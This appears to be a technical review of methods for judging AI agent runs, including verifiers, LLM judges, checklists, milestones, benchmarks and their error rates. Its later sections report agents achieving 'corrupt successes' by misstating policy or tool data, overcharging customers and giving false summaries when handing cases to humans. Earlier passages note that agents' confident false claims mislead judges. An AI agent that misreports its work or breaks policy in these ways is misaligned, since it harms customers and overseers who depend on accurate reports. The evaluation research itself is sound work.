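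Suppose a user asks an agent to add blueberries to their basket at an online grocer and tell them the price. The organic ones have sold out. The agent finds the non-organic ones and clicks "add to basket", but the site requires a login that the user never supplied. The agent reports this, but gives the price per kilo instead of the price per punnet.

| Requirement | Applies? | Points |
|---|---|---|
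| Check whether organic blueberries are available | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Select organic blueberries, if available | No | excluded |
| Select non-organic blueberries, if organic ones are unavailable | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Add the selected blueberries to the basket | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| Report the price of a punnet | Yes | 1 of 2 |

The process score is 11/12, or 0.92. The agent gets all four points for the basket because the login wall was beyond its control and it reported the problem clearly. The outcome is still a failure, since the basket is empty.

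If the organic blueberries had stayed in the sum, the score would have been 11/15, or 0.73. Rosset and colleagues count 0.8 or more as a good process, so the agent would have failed on process for not selecting something that was out of stock.

The verifier penalizes the agent for avoidable errors, such as choosing the wrong product, ignoring a filter or giving up after one attempt. It doesn't penalize the agent for sold-out items, broken sites or security checks that block bots. If the agent finds a way around a block and delivers what the user wanted, the outcome counts as a success.

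To score the outcome, the verifier has to estimate how flexible a reasonable user would be. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users would accept $5.95 rounded to $6, or a table booked through a different platform from the one they named, but would not accept a warranty they didn't ask for. These assumptions are sensible, but a developer whose users care which platform is used would need different ones.

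### Requirements nobody asked for

A model that writes a list of requirements from a request tends to add some that the user didn't make. In one task, the user wanted a live music event from Eventbrite and songs by its artists from Spotify. An early list also included requirements for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the three invented requirements, it earned 5 of 6 and passed. The fix was to tell the model to include only what the task needs and never to grade information the user didn't request.

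Another example in the paper supports this explanation less well. A user wanted the cheapest hotel in Jakarta with a rating of at least 8, and the nearest coffee shop. The agent scored 2 of 8 points on the old list, which the paper attributes to two invented requirements worth four points in total. But removing them leaves 2 of 4, which is still a fail. The agent scored 9 of 9 on the new list, mainly because the verifier reversed its earlier judgment that the agent had not found the cheapest suitable hotel. Changes to the scoring must have mattered as well.

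Scoring against a list can also penalise one error several times. An agent had to find who in two boy bands has the longest last name and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer, and looked up Timberlake's net worth. If every item on the list requires the right person, the agent loses points for both the choice and the lookup. The Universal Verifier instead judges whether each action was reasonable given the agent's conclusions up to that point, so it deducts points only for the wrong choice. The run still fails on outcome because the final answer is wrong.

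AgentProcessBench uses the opposite rule and labels an error and every later step that depends on it as harmful until the agent recovers. That rule measures how many steps the errors affected, while the verifier's rule measures how many separate mistakes the agent made, which is probably what a developer looking for things to fix wants to know.

### Choosing screenshots for each requirement

In 2024, most web runs were short enough for a judge to look at everything. In *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), for example, the agent could take at most 15 steps. *WebVoyager* tested its judge, GPT-4V, with different numbers of screenshots. The judge agreed with people on 75.3% of runs when it saw only the last screenshot, 81.3% when it saw the last three, and 85.3% when it saw them all.

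On longer runs, a developer may have to cut some of the images. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) follows the same protocol with only the last 15 screenshots. In the 60-step hotel booking, those start at step 46, so they leave out the earlier page marked "non-refundable".

*An Illusion of Progress?* introduced WebJudge, which selects images from the whole run instead. It lists the task's key points, rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that score above a threshold. It leaves out the agent's final answer, partly because false statements there often misled the WebVoyager judge. With o4-mini as the model, WebJudge's verdicts matched people's on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager judge.

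The WebVoyager judge's agreement with people also fell sharply on longer runs by OpenAI's Operator agent, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high up to 80 steps. The paper attributes the drop to too many screenshots. But Operator's failed runs were nearly twice as long as its successful ones, so a lenient judge could also agree with people less often on long runs because more of them failed.

WebJudge puts all the selected screenshots into one pool. In the hotel booking, screenshots of search results, dates and prices could crowd out the screenshot with the grey line about cancellation. The Universal Verifier keeps a separate set of screenshots for each requirement, so "the booked room is refundable" gets its own set however many the other requirements use.

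The method still depends on the relevance ratings. The model has a good chance of spotting the grey line at step 38, because it examines one image at a time and is looking for cancellation terms. If it misses the line and gives the page a low rating, the later stages may receive only step 14, where the "refundable only" box is ticked, and treat that as proof. Rosset and colleagues designed the verifier to catch every relevant screenshot, but they don't measure how often it misses one.

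*MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a personal computer, avoids the risk of losing evidence in a selection step by showing the judge the entire run for each requirement. Its tasks have 6.5 requirements on average and its runs up to 100 screenshots, so one verdict can involve 650 images. However, the judge again has to find one detail in a very long input.

### 246 runs with human verdicts

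To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues built CUAVerifierBench, which has 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent. People labelled the outcome and the process of each run. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs, which make up the internal set. Annotators managed by Browserbase, a company with a co-author on the paper, labelled the other 106, with two people on each run.

The table shows errors on outcome. Not every combination of judge and model was tested on the Browserbase set.

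| Model | Judge | Internal: failed runs accepted | Internal: successful runs rejected | Browserbase: failed runs accepted | Browserbase: successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 36% | 12% | – | – |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 15% | 25% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
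| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

In the paper's main comparison, the Universal Verifier accepts 1–8% of failed runs, while the older judges accept at least 45% (WebVoyager) and at least 22% (WebJudge). But the verifier also rejects nearly a third of successful runs.

Both sets are small. The published rates imply that the internal set has 59 failed runs, so a judge that accepted none of them could still have an underlying false acceptance rate of up to 6%. The Browserbase set has only about 17 successful runs, so its false rejection rates are based on very few cases.

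### Does the verifier agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

Rosset and colleagues claim that the Universal Verifier agrees with human annotators about as well as the annotators agree with each other. On the Browserbase set, its Cohen's kappa with the human outcome labels is 0.58, while the two annotators' kappa with each other is 0.53 to 0.57. But the annotators had seen the verifier's verdict before they settled on the labels used to calculate the 0.58.

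The annotators judged each run twice. They first saw the request, the run and the verifier's list of requirements, but not its scores. They then saw its scores and reasoning and said whether they agreed. On the initial judgements, the verifier's kappa with the annotators was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between the annotators. The verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had initially considered successful.

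Seeing the verdict made the annotators much stricter. Of the 34 outcome judgements they changed, 31 went from success to failure. The published error rates imply that they counted about 30 of the 106 runs as successful beforehand and about 17 afterwards.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had passed a run in which the agent searched for the cheapest used Porsche 911 meeting several conditions, because the agent had set all the right filters. The verifier found a cheaper car in the same results. In other cases, annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation. The 0.39 probably understates the verifier's accuracy, since annotators missed real errors, and the 0.58 probably overstates it.

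The labels on the internal set don't have this problem, but Rosset and colleagues developed the verifier on those runs. The lead author checked design changes against the same 140 labels over 32 experiments, so the 1% doesn't come from unseen data. The team also wrote the guidelines that both the annotators and the verifier follow. One of the team's experts applied them to 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled successful and rejected eight. A developer who defines success differently would probably see lower agreement with the verifier.

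The verifier's kappa for process was 0.59 on the internal set and 0.43 on the Browserbase set. The Browserbase annotators agreed with each other at 0.36 to 0.45, so people also find process harder to judge than outcome.

Rosset and colleagues also used the verifier to rescore three benchmarks. On WebVoyager's tasks, Fara-7B's success rate was 74.6% according to the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% according to the Universal Verifier. The true rate is probably in between. It would be about 55% if the verifier made errors at the same rates as on the internal set.

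### How much comes from the newer model

Running the older judges on GPT-5.2 removes much of the main reported difference. On the internal set, the WebVoyager judge accepts 10% of failed runs instead of 45%, but it also rejects 44% of successful runs instead of 24%, so the new model mostly makes it stricter. The WebVoyager judge's kappa rises from 0.31 to 0.43, while WebJudge's falls from 0.44 to 0.33. The Universal Verifier reaches 0.64 with the same model.

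Rosset and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the verifier's design. Their results with older models support this. With GPT-4o, the verifier's kappa is 0.53, against 0.31 for the WebVoyager judge, and with o4-mini it is 0.59, against 0.44 for WebJudge. But the near-zero false acceptance rate also depends on the newer model, since the verifier accepts 36% of failed runs when it uses GPT-4o. The verifier is more accurate overall with GPT-5 than with GPT-5.2. With GPT-5, it accepts 5% of failed runs, rejects 21% of successful ones and reaches a kappa of 0.72.

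It is less clear which part of the design helps. Rosset and colleagues credit the verifier's screenshot selection, but they also estimate that better requirement lists alone produced about half of the improvement in kappa during development. They never tested the finished system with one stage removed at a time. The verifier also makes dozens of calls where the WebVoyager judge makes one, and unlike either of the judges it was compared with, it reads both the actions and the final answer.

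### An AI agent tries to build the verifier

Rosset and colleagues then tested whether an AI agent could do their job. They kept the verifier's 3,000 lines of code, deleted its 2,000 lines of prompts, and asked Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to rewrite them. The agent had the team's design principles and could test each version on the internal set. It had to raise kappa without accepting more failed runs, and the software undid any change that broke this rule.

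The agent took about a day, compared with three weeks for the human expert, and its kappa levelled off at around 0.55. The paper describes this as roughly 70% of expert quality, although 0.55 is nearer to 80% of the expert's 0.7. But the agent started with working code and principles that had taken the team weeks to find.

It mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual cases, while the human expert drew broader lessons. For example, the verifier was failing many runs for minor faults, such as an unsupported remark that most Coursera courses are free to audit. The expert wrote a general rule to separate minor faults from critical ones, and agreement with the labels rose sharply.

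When the agent started from the expert's best version instead, it improved that version. Its most useful change was to include the score from the list in the input to the final stage. If the score was 95% or higher, the verifier had to identify a specific critical problem before it could fail the run. Part of the improvement may be luck, though, since kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 when nothing had changed.

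*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) automates a similar process. A model reads the cases where the judge's verdict was wrong, rewrites the criteria, and keeps the version that agrees best with a separate set of labelled runs. In the paper's customer-service test, that set had 26 runs, only four of them successful, so the choice of version could easily be due to chance.

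### An outside check on itemised scoring

No independent group appears to have tested the Universal Verifier on its own data, but a ServiceNow study, *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026), tested a simpler kind of itemised scoring. Five models planned sequences of tool calls for 3,808 synthetic office tasks, each in an easy, a medium and a hard wording. Six judges gave every plan a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four items: the right tools, the right parameters, the right order and complete coverage of the request. A program also scored the plans against a known solution. A judge's *alignment* is 100% minus the average distance between its scores and the program's.

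Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests, without the solution to consult, all six judges levelled off at 77–82%, whatever their size. Their full results vary more, with alignment of 69–73% on plans by the weakest model and 83–85% on plans by Llama 3.3 70B. But judges scoring the same model's plans differed by at most about four points, so a stronger judge helped very little.

The plateau may reflect the prompt more than the judges. The prompt set full marks as the default score. A judge that always gave full marks, without checking anything, would have an alignment equal to the plans' average score, because its distance from the program on each item would be exactly the points the plan had lost. If the plans averaged about 80%, the judge's alignment would also be about 80%. Changing the default to 0.5 raised alignment by 5.6 points for the weakest model's plans but by no more than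 one point for the three strongest models'. Verma and colleagues therefore attribute the plateau mainly to the difficulty of the tasks when the plans come from capable models.

Scoring the four items separately raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form assessment when one judge scored one model's plans with the solution in view. With another judge and another model, the gain was 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, and the free-form assessment did slightly better on hard requests. The four items were the same for every task, so the experiment didn't test lists written for each task, like the Universal Verifier's.

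## VeriCUA: single verdicts, checklists and milestones on the same runs

Li and colleagues tested OS-Themis on one collection of runs, and Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on another, so their scores can't show whether judging by milestones or by requirements works better. *VeriCUA*, an October 2026 paper from Google and the University of Hong Kong, comes closer to an answer by giving the same runs to three existing kinds of judge, all using Gemini 3 Flash. (Another paper from the same month has the same name.) The first judge gives a single verdict in one pass, the second works through a checklist, and the third is a simplified OS-Themis that checks milestones. The paper also tests its own method, which gathers further evidence with tools.

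The hardest runs come from a data set that Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *OSReward*. The data set has 1,019 runs by agents on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three annotators labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers settled their disagreements. The annotators had disagreed on most of the 284 runs in the hard subset. Sun and colleagues chose more failures for this subset, so only 86 of its runs succeeded.

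VeriCUA tested 27 models as single-pass judges on the data. Each judge read the agent's thoughts and actions at every step but saw only the last five screenshots. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of all runs and 69.7% of the hard ones. Across all 27 judges, two thirds of the errors came from accepting unfinished tasks.

The judges relied mostly on the text. Without it, their accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of their verdicts changed. Showing them different screenshots changed only 5–7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness. A failed run with a confident commentary therefore has a good chance of passing.

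### Why accuracy and balanced accuracy disagree

*VeriCUA* reports these results on the hard subset. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies and the numbers of successful and failed runs:

| Judge | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Successful runs accepted | Failed runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 57.4% | 64.8% | 84% | 46% |
| Checklist | 63.4% | 62.5% | 60% | 65% |
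| Milestones | 65.7% | 63.2% | 57% | 70% |
| VeriCUA | 70.4% | 68.3% | 63% | 74% |
| Reject every run | 69.7% | 50.0% | 0% | 100% |

The milestone judge has the highest accuracy of the three existing judges, but the single-pass judge has the highest balanced accuracy. Compared with the single-pass judge, the checklist judge correctly rejects about 37 more failed runs but wrongly rejects about 20 more successful ones. This nets 17 more correct verdicts, or 6 points of accuracy. Because the subset has more than twice as many failures as successes, the checklist judge gains only 19 points of accuracy on the failures and loses 23 on the successes, which lowers its balanced accuracy.

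The milestone judge has the same tradeoff, to a slightly greater degree. If its error rates stayed the same on other runs, it would be more accurate than the single-pass judge when more than about 53% of runs failed, and less accurate when fewer did. Each balanced accuracy in the table has a margin of error of five to six points, so the ranking of the three judges by that measure could easily be due to chance.

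None of the three judges would be a good filter for training data from such hard tasks. Only 40% of the runs the single-pass judge accepted had succeeded, compared with 43% for the checklist judge and 45% for the milestone judge.

The other collections don't produce a consistent ranking either. These are the balanced accuracies:

| Runs | Single pass | Checklist | Milestones | VeriCUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
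| OSReward, hard subset | 64.8% | 62.5% | 63.2% | 68.3% |
| OSReward, all | 83.1% | 82.6% | 79.8% | 86.3% |
| WebArena (websites) | 79.8% | 81.8% | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| AndroidWorld (phones) | 89.6% | 90.7% | 89.0% | 94.1% |
| OSWorld (desktops) | 73.7% | 78.2% | 79.0% | 81.2% |

Checking milestones helped on OSWorld but did worse than a single verdict on WebArena, where its plain accuracy was also lower, at 75.4% compared with 79.6%. OS-Themis also did worse than a plain judge on the web runs in AgentRewardBench, so milestones may suit websites less well. The result also depends on which agent produced the runs. On WebArena, the milestone judge was slightly more accurate than the single-pass judge on runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 6 points less accurate on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

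The VeriCUA researchers ran their own reduced versions of the rival judges. They merged the checklist judge's four stages into one call, and the roles in OS-Themis, the milestone judge, into two calls with at most four milestones and eight screenshots. Raising those limits to six milestones and 12 screenshots increased the milestone judge's mean balanced accuracy from 74.2% to 75.9%, still slightly below the checklist judge's 76.8%. But the larger version still didn't restore the separate roles, and Li and colleagues had found that removing any one of them lowered accuracy.

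The three judges also received different information about each run. Only the single-pass judge read the agent's written reasoning, and it saw three screenshots, while the others could see six or eight. Reading the agent's own account of its progress may partly explain its leniency. If so, the table doesn't isolate the effect of asking for one verdict.

### What a stronger model changed

The researchers repeated the test on the hard subset with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model, as the checklist and milestone judges. Both judges became stricter. The checklist judge accepted 48% of the successful runs, down from 60%, and rejected 69% of the failed ones, up from 65%. The milestone judge accepted 48% of the successful runs, down from 57%, and rejected 74% of the failed ones, up from 70%. Plain accuracy barely changed, but balanced accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the checklist and 2.1 for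 the milestones.

Sun and colleagues' single-pass judge also became stricter when its model changed from Gemini 3 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of successful hard runs it accepted fell from 86% to 62%, and the share of failed ones it rejected rose from 44% to 62%. Its accuracy rose from 57.0% to 61.6%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 65.2% to 61.6%. The WebVoyager judge became much stricter when Rosset and colleagues moved it to GPT-5.2. A developer who upgrades a judge's model should check both error rates again, because higher accuracy on a set of mostly failed runs may only mean that the judge rejects more runs.

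VeriCUA became stricter too, but it was the only one of these methods whose balanced accuracy rose. The gain was 0.9 points, which is too small to mean much.

### Inspecting the run before writing the requirements

For a recording, VeriCUA first inspects the steps, the screenshots and sometimes *accessibility trees*, which describe the contents of a screen as text. On a live machine, it first looks for relevant apps, folders and databases. The model then writes a list of requirements and marks each as soft or hard, where hard means that the task fails without it.

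To keep the agent's mistakes out of the list, every hard requirement in VeriCUA must come from the user's instruction. The model may use what it has seen only to clarify what a requirement means and where to look for evidence. For example, if the task is to save a note, the model can check the folder where the app keeps its notes, but it can't make that folder an extra condition. The paper doesn't test how well this rule works or whether inspecting first improves the list.

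Next, the model chooses checks one at a time, based on what it has found so far. It can search the list of actions, enlarge part of a screenshot or extract its text. On a live machine, it can also read files and query databases. The surrounding software labels each piece of evidence. A screenshot taken after an action, or the contents of a file, is *attested* evidence of the task's state, while the agent's claim to have finished is only *asserted*. The model can use asserted evidence to guide its search, but not to establish that a requirement is met.

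In the hotel booking, the agent's closing message is asserted. The ticked box at step 14 is attested, but it shows only the state of a filter at that step and gives no evidence about the room booked later. Only the room page or the booking itself could support "the booked rate is refundable".

VeriCUA then uses fixed rules to mark each requirement as *met*, *unmet* or *unknown*. For recordings, it searches the evidence up to three times, looking first for support and then for contradictions. A requirement is met only if every search finds attested support, and unmet only if separate checks contradict it. The run passes if every hard requirement is met and fails if any is unmet.

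Otherwise the run is unresolved. On a live machine, VeriCUA abstains. On a recording, it falls back on a single-pass verdict that the model gave before the search began and that was hidden from the later searches. If only one check finds the grey "non-refundable" line at step 38 of a recording, the requirement stays unknown, and VeriCUA uses the single-pass verdict unless another requirement is unmet.

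### How much the search adds

On recordings, VeriCUA had higher accuracy and balanced accuracy than the three other methods on all five collections. In one of the paper's examples, a map shown 18 steps before the end of a phone recording included a closer park than the one the agent had chosen. VeriCUA found the closer park, while two of the three other methods accepted the run.

Much of the lead on the hard subset probably comes from the fallback verdict, though. In a follow-up analysis, *VeriCUA* reports that the model rejected 185 of the 284 hard runs before searching, 148 of them correctly. The initial verdict was therefore right on 197 runs, an accuracy of 69.4% and a balanced accuracy of 65.9%, compared with 70.4% and 68.3% for the finished method. On the full set, the same calculation gives 84.7% and 83.8% before the search, compared with 87.2% and 86.3% afterwards.

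If the settings matched those of the main test, the search added only one to three points, and most of VeriCUA's 13-point accuracy lead over the rival single-pass judge on hard runs would come from a stricter single pass. This is consistent with a comparison in the paper's appendix, where Sun and colleagues' single-pass judge, also using Gemini 3 Flash, had higher balanced accuracy than VeriCUA on the full set (88.2% against 86.3%).

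On WebArena, VeriCUA used the fallback for 23% of runs. In a separate WebArena test, the search settled 33% of runs when it had only screenshots and 75% when it also had accessibility trees, but the verdicts were 80.0% accurate in both cases.

The search is more useful for confirming failures. On the full OSReward set, 83.8% of the model's initial rejections were correct. The search also labelled the run a failure in only 29% of these cases, but 92.7% of those rejections were correct.

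VeriCUA makes many more model calls than the other judges, so its researchers also tried to equalise the effort. They applied the single-pass judge ten times to each run, set a step limit for the checklist judge and restricted VeriCUA's search. On the hard runs, VeriCUA then scored 68.7%, the checklist judge 64.5% and the single-pass judge 58.5%. Ten passes raised the single-pass judge's score by only about one point, so repetition alone doesn't explain VeriCUA's lead. But the researchers published only plain accuracy for this test, and rejecting every run would have scored 69.7%.

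Spending the money on a better model may work as well as running VeriCUA with a cheaper one. One call per run to Claude Opus 4.8 gave a balanced accuracy of 69.7% on the hard subset, slightly above VeriCUA with Gemini 3 Flash. Sun and colleagues report that judging all 1,019 runs once costs about $100 with Opus and under $3 with Gemini 3 Flash. VeriCUA used roughly 40 times as many tokens per run as a typical call by one of its rivals, so with Gemini 3 Flash it might cost about as much as a single Opus call per run. Sun and colleagues also trained a small single-pass judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, which reached 61.9% on the hard runs and cost $1.36 for the whole set.

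### Checking the live machine, with the option to abstain

VeriCUA's advantage is clearer when it can inspect the machine after the agent has finished. The researchers compared it with a judge that saw only the final screenshot and with a script that a model wrote for each task. ScienceBoard, the third environment, consists of tasks in scientific software. The middle columns show the share of failed runs that each method accepted:

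| Environment | Final screenshot | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% |

An abstention counts as a rejection here, which lowers VeriCUA's false acceptance rate but can also lower the share of successful runs it accepts. On OSWorld, it accepted 71% of the successful runs, compared with 75% for the screenshot judge and 78% for the scripts. The published rates imply that it abstained on nearly all the successful runs it missed and wrongly rejected only about four. A developer could send the abstentions to a person, who would have to review about a fifth of the runs.

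On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA accepted more of the successful runs than either of the other two methods and fewer of the failed ones, so it isn't just stricter. However, the comparison included only 41 failed runs, of which VeriCUA accepted three. In one AndroidWorld run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Both other methods accepted the run, but VeriCUA found the extra files on the phone.

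The researchers also changed what VeriCUA could inspect, keeping the rest of the method the same. When it could see only the phone's screen, it reached a verdict on 45% of the runs and accepted 58% of the successful ones. With access to files and app data as well, it reached a verdict on 82% and accepted 88% of the successful ones. It wrongly accepted three runs in each case. The stored data mainly helped it confirm successes that it couldn't establish from the screen.

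Some of the apparent errors come from wrong reference labels. According to *VeriCUA*, about 18 of its 28 false acceptances on OSWorld were successful runs that the benchmark's script had marked as failures.

### The same checklist for a program and a model

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares a program and a language model applying the same checklist. It has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with an average of about seven checks per task. The program and the model each checked the same 120 completed runs, which people also judged.

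The program read files and application data directly. The model read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and looked at their screenshots. It could also request more. The program agreed with people on 113 of the 120 runs (94%) and the model on 95 (79%).

The gap was much smaller on single checks, where agreement was 97.3% for the program and 92.2% for the model. As with the subgoals in OSWorld-Pro, small error rates add up when a run has to pass every check, although a mistake on one check doesn't change the verdict if the run fails another.

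Many of the mistakes the model missed were tiny on the screen. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed both words into one. The sheet looks nearly the same either way, but a program that reads the cells would detect the error.

The programs became this reliable only after Wei and colleagues used a model judge to find faults in them. They ran 450 practice tasks and compared each program's verdicts with the judge's. They traced 76 disagreements to faulty programs and repaired 68 of them automatically. One program had rejected a correctly tagged set of photos because it looked for the tags in the wrong database. Before the repairs, the programs matched human verdicts on about 85% of the 120 runs, only 6 points more than the model judge did.

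The choice of tasks also favours programs. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with at least one requirement that a program couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right boxes. Their comparison is good evidence for using a program when the program can read the answer, but it doesn't show how the two methods compare on tasks that depend on appearance.

### Tools don't always reduce false acceptance

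AJ-Bench, by Shi and colleagues, has 155 tasks and 516 runs, and lets judges explore a rebuilt environment or search the web. These tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.64 to 0.77. But Gemini 3 Pro, a better model, scored 0.75 from the record alone, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools.

The effect of tools varied widely between kinds of task, which the averages don't show. On Excel tasks, tools lowered GPT-5 mini's false acceptance rate from 37% to 9%, though on only 38 runs. On 129 file-organising runs, DeepSeek accepted about half of the failed runs with or without tools. Tools improved its score there by reducing the share of successful runs it wrongly rejected from 30% to 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse on the file tasks with tools, much as some judges did on AgentHorizon.

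Shi and colleagues also examined why DeepSeek made mistakes when it had tools. On the file tasks, it rarely skipped a needed tool call or chose the wrong tool. In 56% of its errors it misread the tool's output, and in another 37% it had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. In one run, the agent was supposed to move every file with duplicate content into a separate folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge found all seven leftover copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but accepted the run because it found the agent's reading "defensible".

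### Scoring whole runs to choose the best one

The best results for scoring whole runs come from using judges differently, to pick one of several attempts an agent makes at the same task. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves these choices without training a new model or using tools.

A judge that scores runs from 1 to 8 often gives two of them the same score. In an April 2026 post about the method, Kwok and colleagues report ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. But a language model doesn't produce just one score. It assigns a probability to each possible score, and the usual method keeps only the most likely. Kwok and colleagues use the average instead, weighted by those probabilities:

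score = Σ k × P(k)

where P(k) is the probability that the model gives to score k. Suppose the model gives one run a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, and gives another run 30%, 60% and 10%. Both would normally get a 4. The weighted scores are 4.2 and 3.8, so the first run wins.

Kwok and colleagues then use a scale with more levels, score each run repeatedly, and score several criteria separately. All three changes improved the judge's choices. Scoring criteria separately resembles using a checklist, so their results don't support asking only one broad question about a run.

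In the April test, Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each Terminal-Bench task five times, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, scored the attempts. Gemini picked the better of two runs 78.9% of the time, and choosing attempts by its scores raised the success rate from 81.8% to 86.4%. The later paper reports success rates of 86.5% on Terminal-Bench and 78.2% on the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In the April SWE-bench test, the attempts came from three models.

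This gain is useful to a developer who can run several attempts, but it doesn't show that the judge can tell whether a run is complete. About one in seven of the chosen Terminal-Bench runs had failed. The judge has to choose one of the five attempts even if all of them failed.

Certifying a run requires a pass mark that means the same thing on every task, but choosing between attempts at one task only requires ranking them correctly. Suppose a judge gives half a point too much to every run that ends with a confident message. If all five attempts end that way, their ranking doesn't change, but the extra half point can lift a failed run over a fixed pass mark. Repeated scoring reduces random variation but does not remove this kind of shared bias, which may be why ten passes helped the single-pass judge so little in VeriCUA's test.

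In the hotel example, five attempts might all end with a non-refundable room. The judge could correctly prefer the one with the lowest price and the best location, and the user still wouldn't be able to cancel.

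## When a faulty step should change the verdict, and how step results add up

A developer who has a verdict on every step, milestone or requirement still needs a single decision about the run. That means choosing which faults count against the run and how to combine verdicts that are sometimes wrong.

### Four kinds of fault

Agents repair many of their errors. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes an airline agent that misspelled a customer's ID in its first lookup and corrected it in the next. An error like that shouldn't change the verdict, provided the repair is complete. If an agent emails a bank statement to the wrong person, sending it again to the right one is not a complete repair, because the agent can't take back the first email.

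Other errors make the result wrong. If Mohammadi's support-desk agent refunds the full price despite a restocking fee, the shop has paid too much, and the run has failed no matter how well the other steps went.

An agent can also do harm even when its result is correct. In another run from Cao and colleagues, a customer with a regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. The agent looked up her membership, saw that it was regular, and correctly left the database unchanged. But when it transferred the case to a human, it described her as a Gold member in its summary, so that person might well approve compensation she wasn't owed.

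Finally, an agent can skip a required procedure and still get the right result. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for regulated customer service, gives the example of an agent that correctly files a bank customer's payment dispute but doesn't give the customer the required disclosures. The benchmark therefore gives separate verdicts on the result and the process.

Whether a side effect or a skipped procedure should fail the run depends on the task. Rosset and colleagues treat an unrequested warranty as a failed outcome because a reasonable user wouldn't accept it. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes that a procedural requirement should count where the workflow needs it, and only if the run contains evidence, such as a tool call, that the agent met it. At a regulated bank, for example, giving the required disclosures is part of the job, so a run without them is incomplete.

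### Successes that broke the rules

Cao and colleagues measured how often agents on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, succeed while breaking the rules. Three agents attempted each retail and airline task four times. GPT-5 then judged the runs, using the company's policy, the expected solution and the full transcript. Six of its yes-or-no questions decided whether a success counted:

- Did the agent's actions comply with the policy?
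- Did it describe the policy accurately?
- Did it do what it said it had done?
- Did it report the data from its tools accurately?
- Did it respect the customer's stated wishes?
- Did it answer the customer's direct questions?

A run is a *corrupt success* if the benchmark passes it but the answer to at least one question is no. The *gated* success rate counts only the runs that the benchmark passes and that get six yeses:

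| Agent | Retail, benchmark | Retail, gated | Airline, benchmark | Airline, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |

The share of successes that were corrupt ranged from 27% for GPT-5 to 78% for Mistral on airline tasks. GPT-5 stayed in first place, but in retail Mistral went from 7 points ahead of Kimi to 11 points behind. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but only 24% if every attempt also had to pass the six checks.

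Most of the judge's flags seem to be right. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 124. The published rates imply about 296 successful airline runs. If the judge missed no violations, about 172 of those runs were sound, and it wrongly flagged 7 of them, or 4%. But it may have missed some, since the manual reading covered only flagged runs. That is a concern because GPT-5 was both the judge and the top-ranked agent.

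The change in ranking comes from the retail tasks, where the researchers didn't read every case. A spot check of 150 of the judge's assessments confirmed 89% of them. But even if a tenth of the flags on Mistral's runs were wrong and all of those on Kimi's were right, Mistral would rise only to 21%, still below Kimi's 27%.

Many of these "procedural" violations are bad outcomes that the database check missed. By the published counts, 95 of the 178 violations in the airline runs were false statements about policy or data, and 50 were breaches of policy. In one run, the agent moved a customer to the right flights but told him that the second one left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. In another, the customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209.

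The rate of rule-breaking also depends on which rules count. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found violations in 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet on tau2-bench. But one violation, found in 128 of 140 runs, was sending the customer a message and calling a tool in the same turn. The system's protocol forbids this, but it need not affect the customer.

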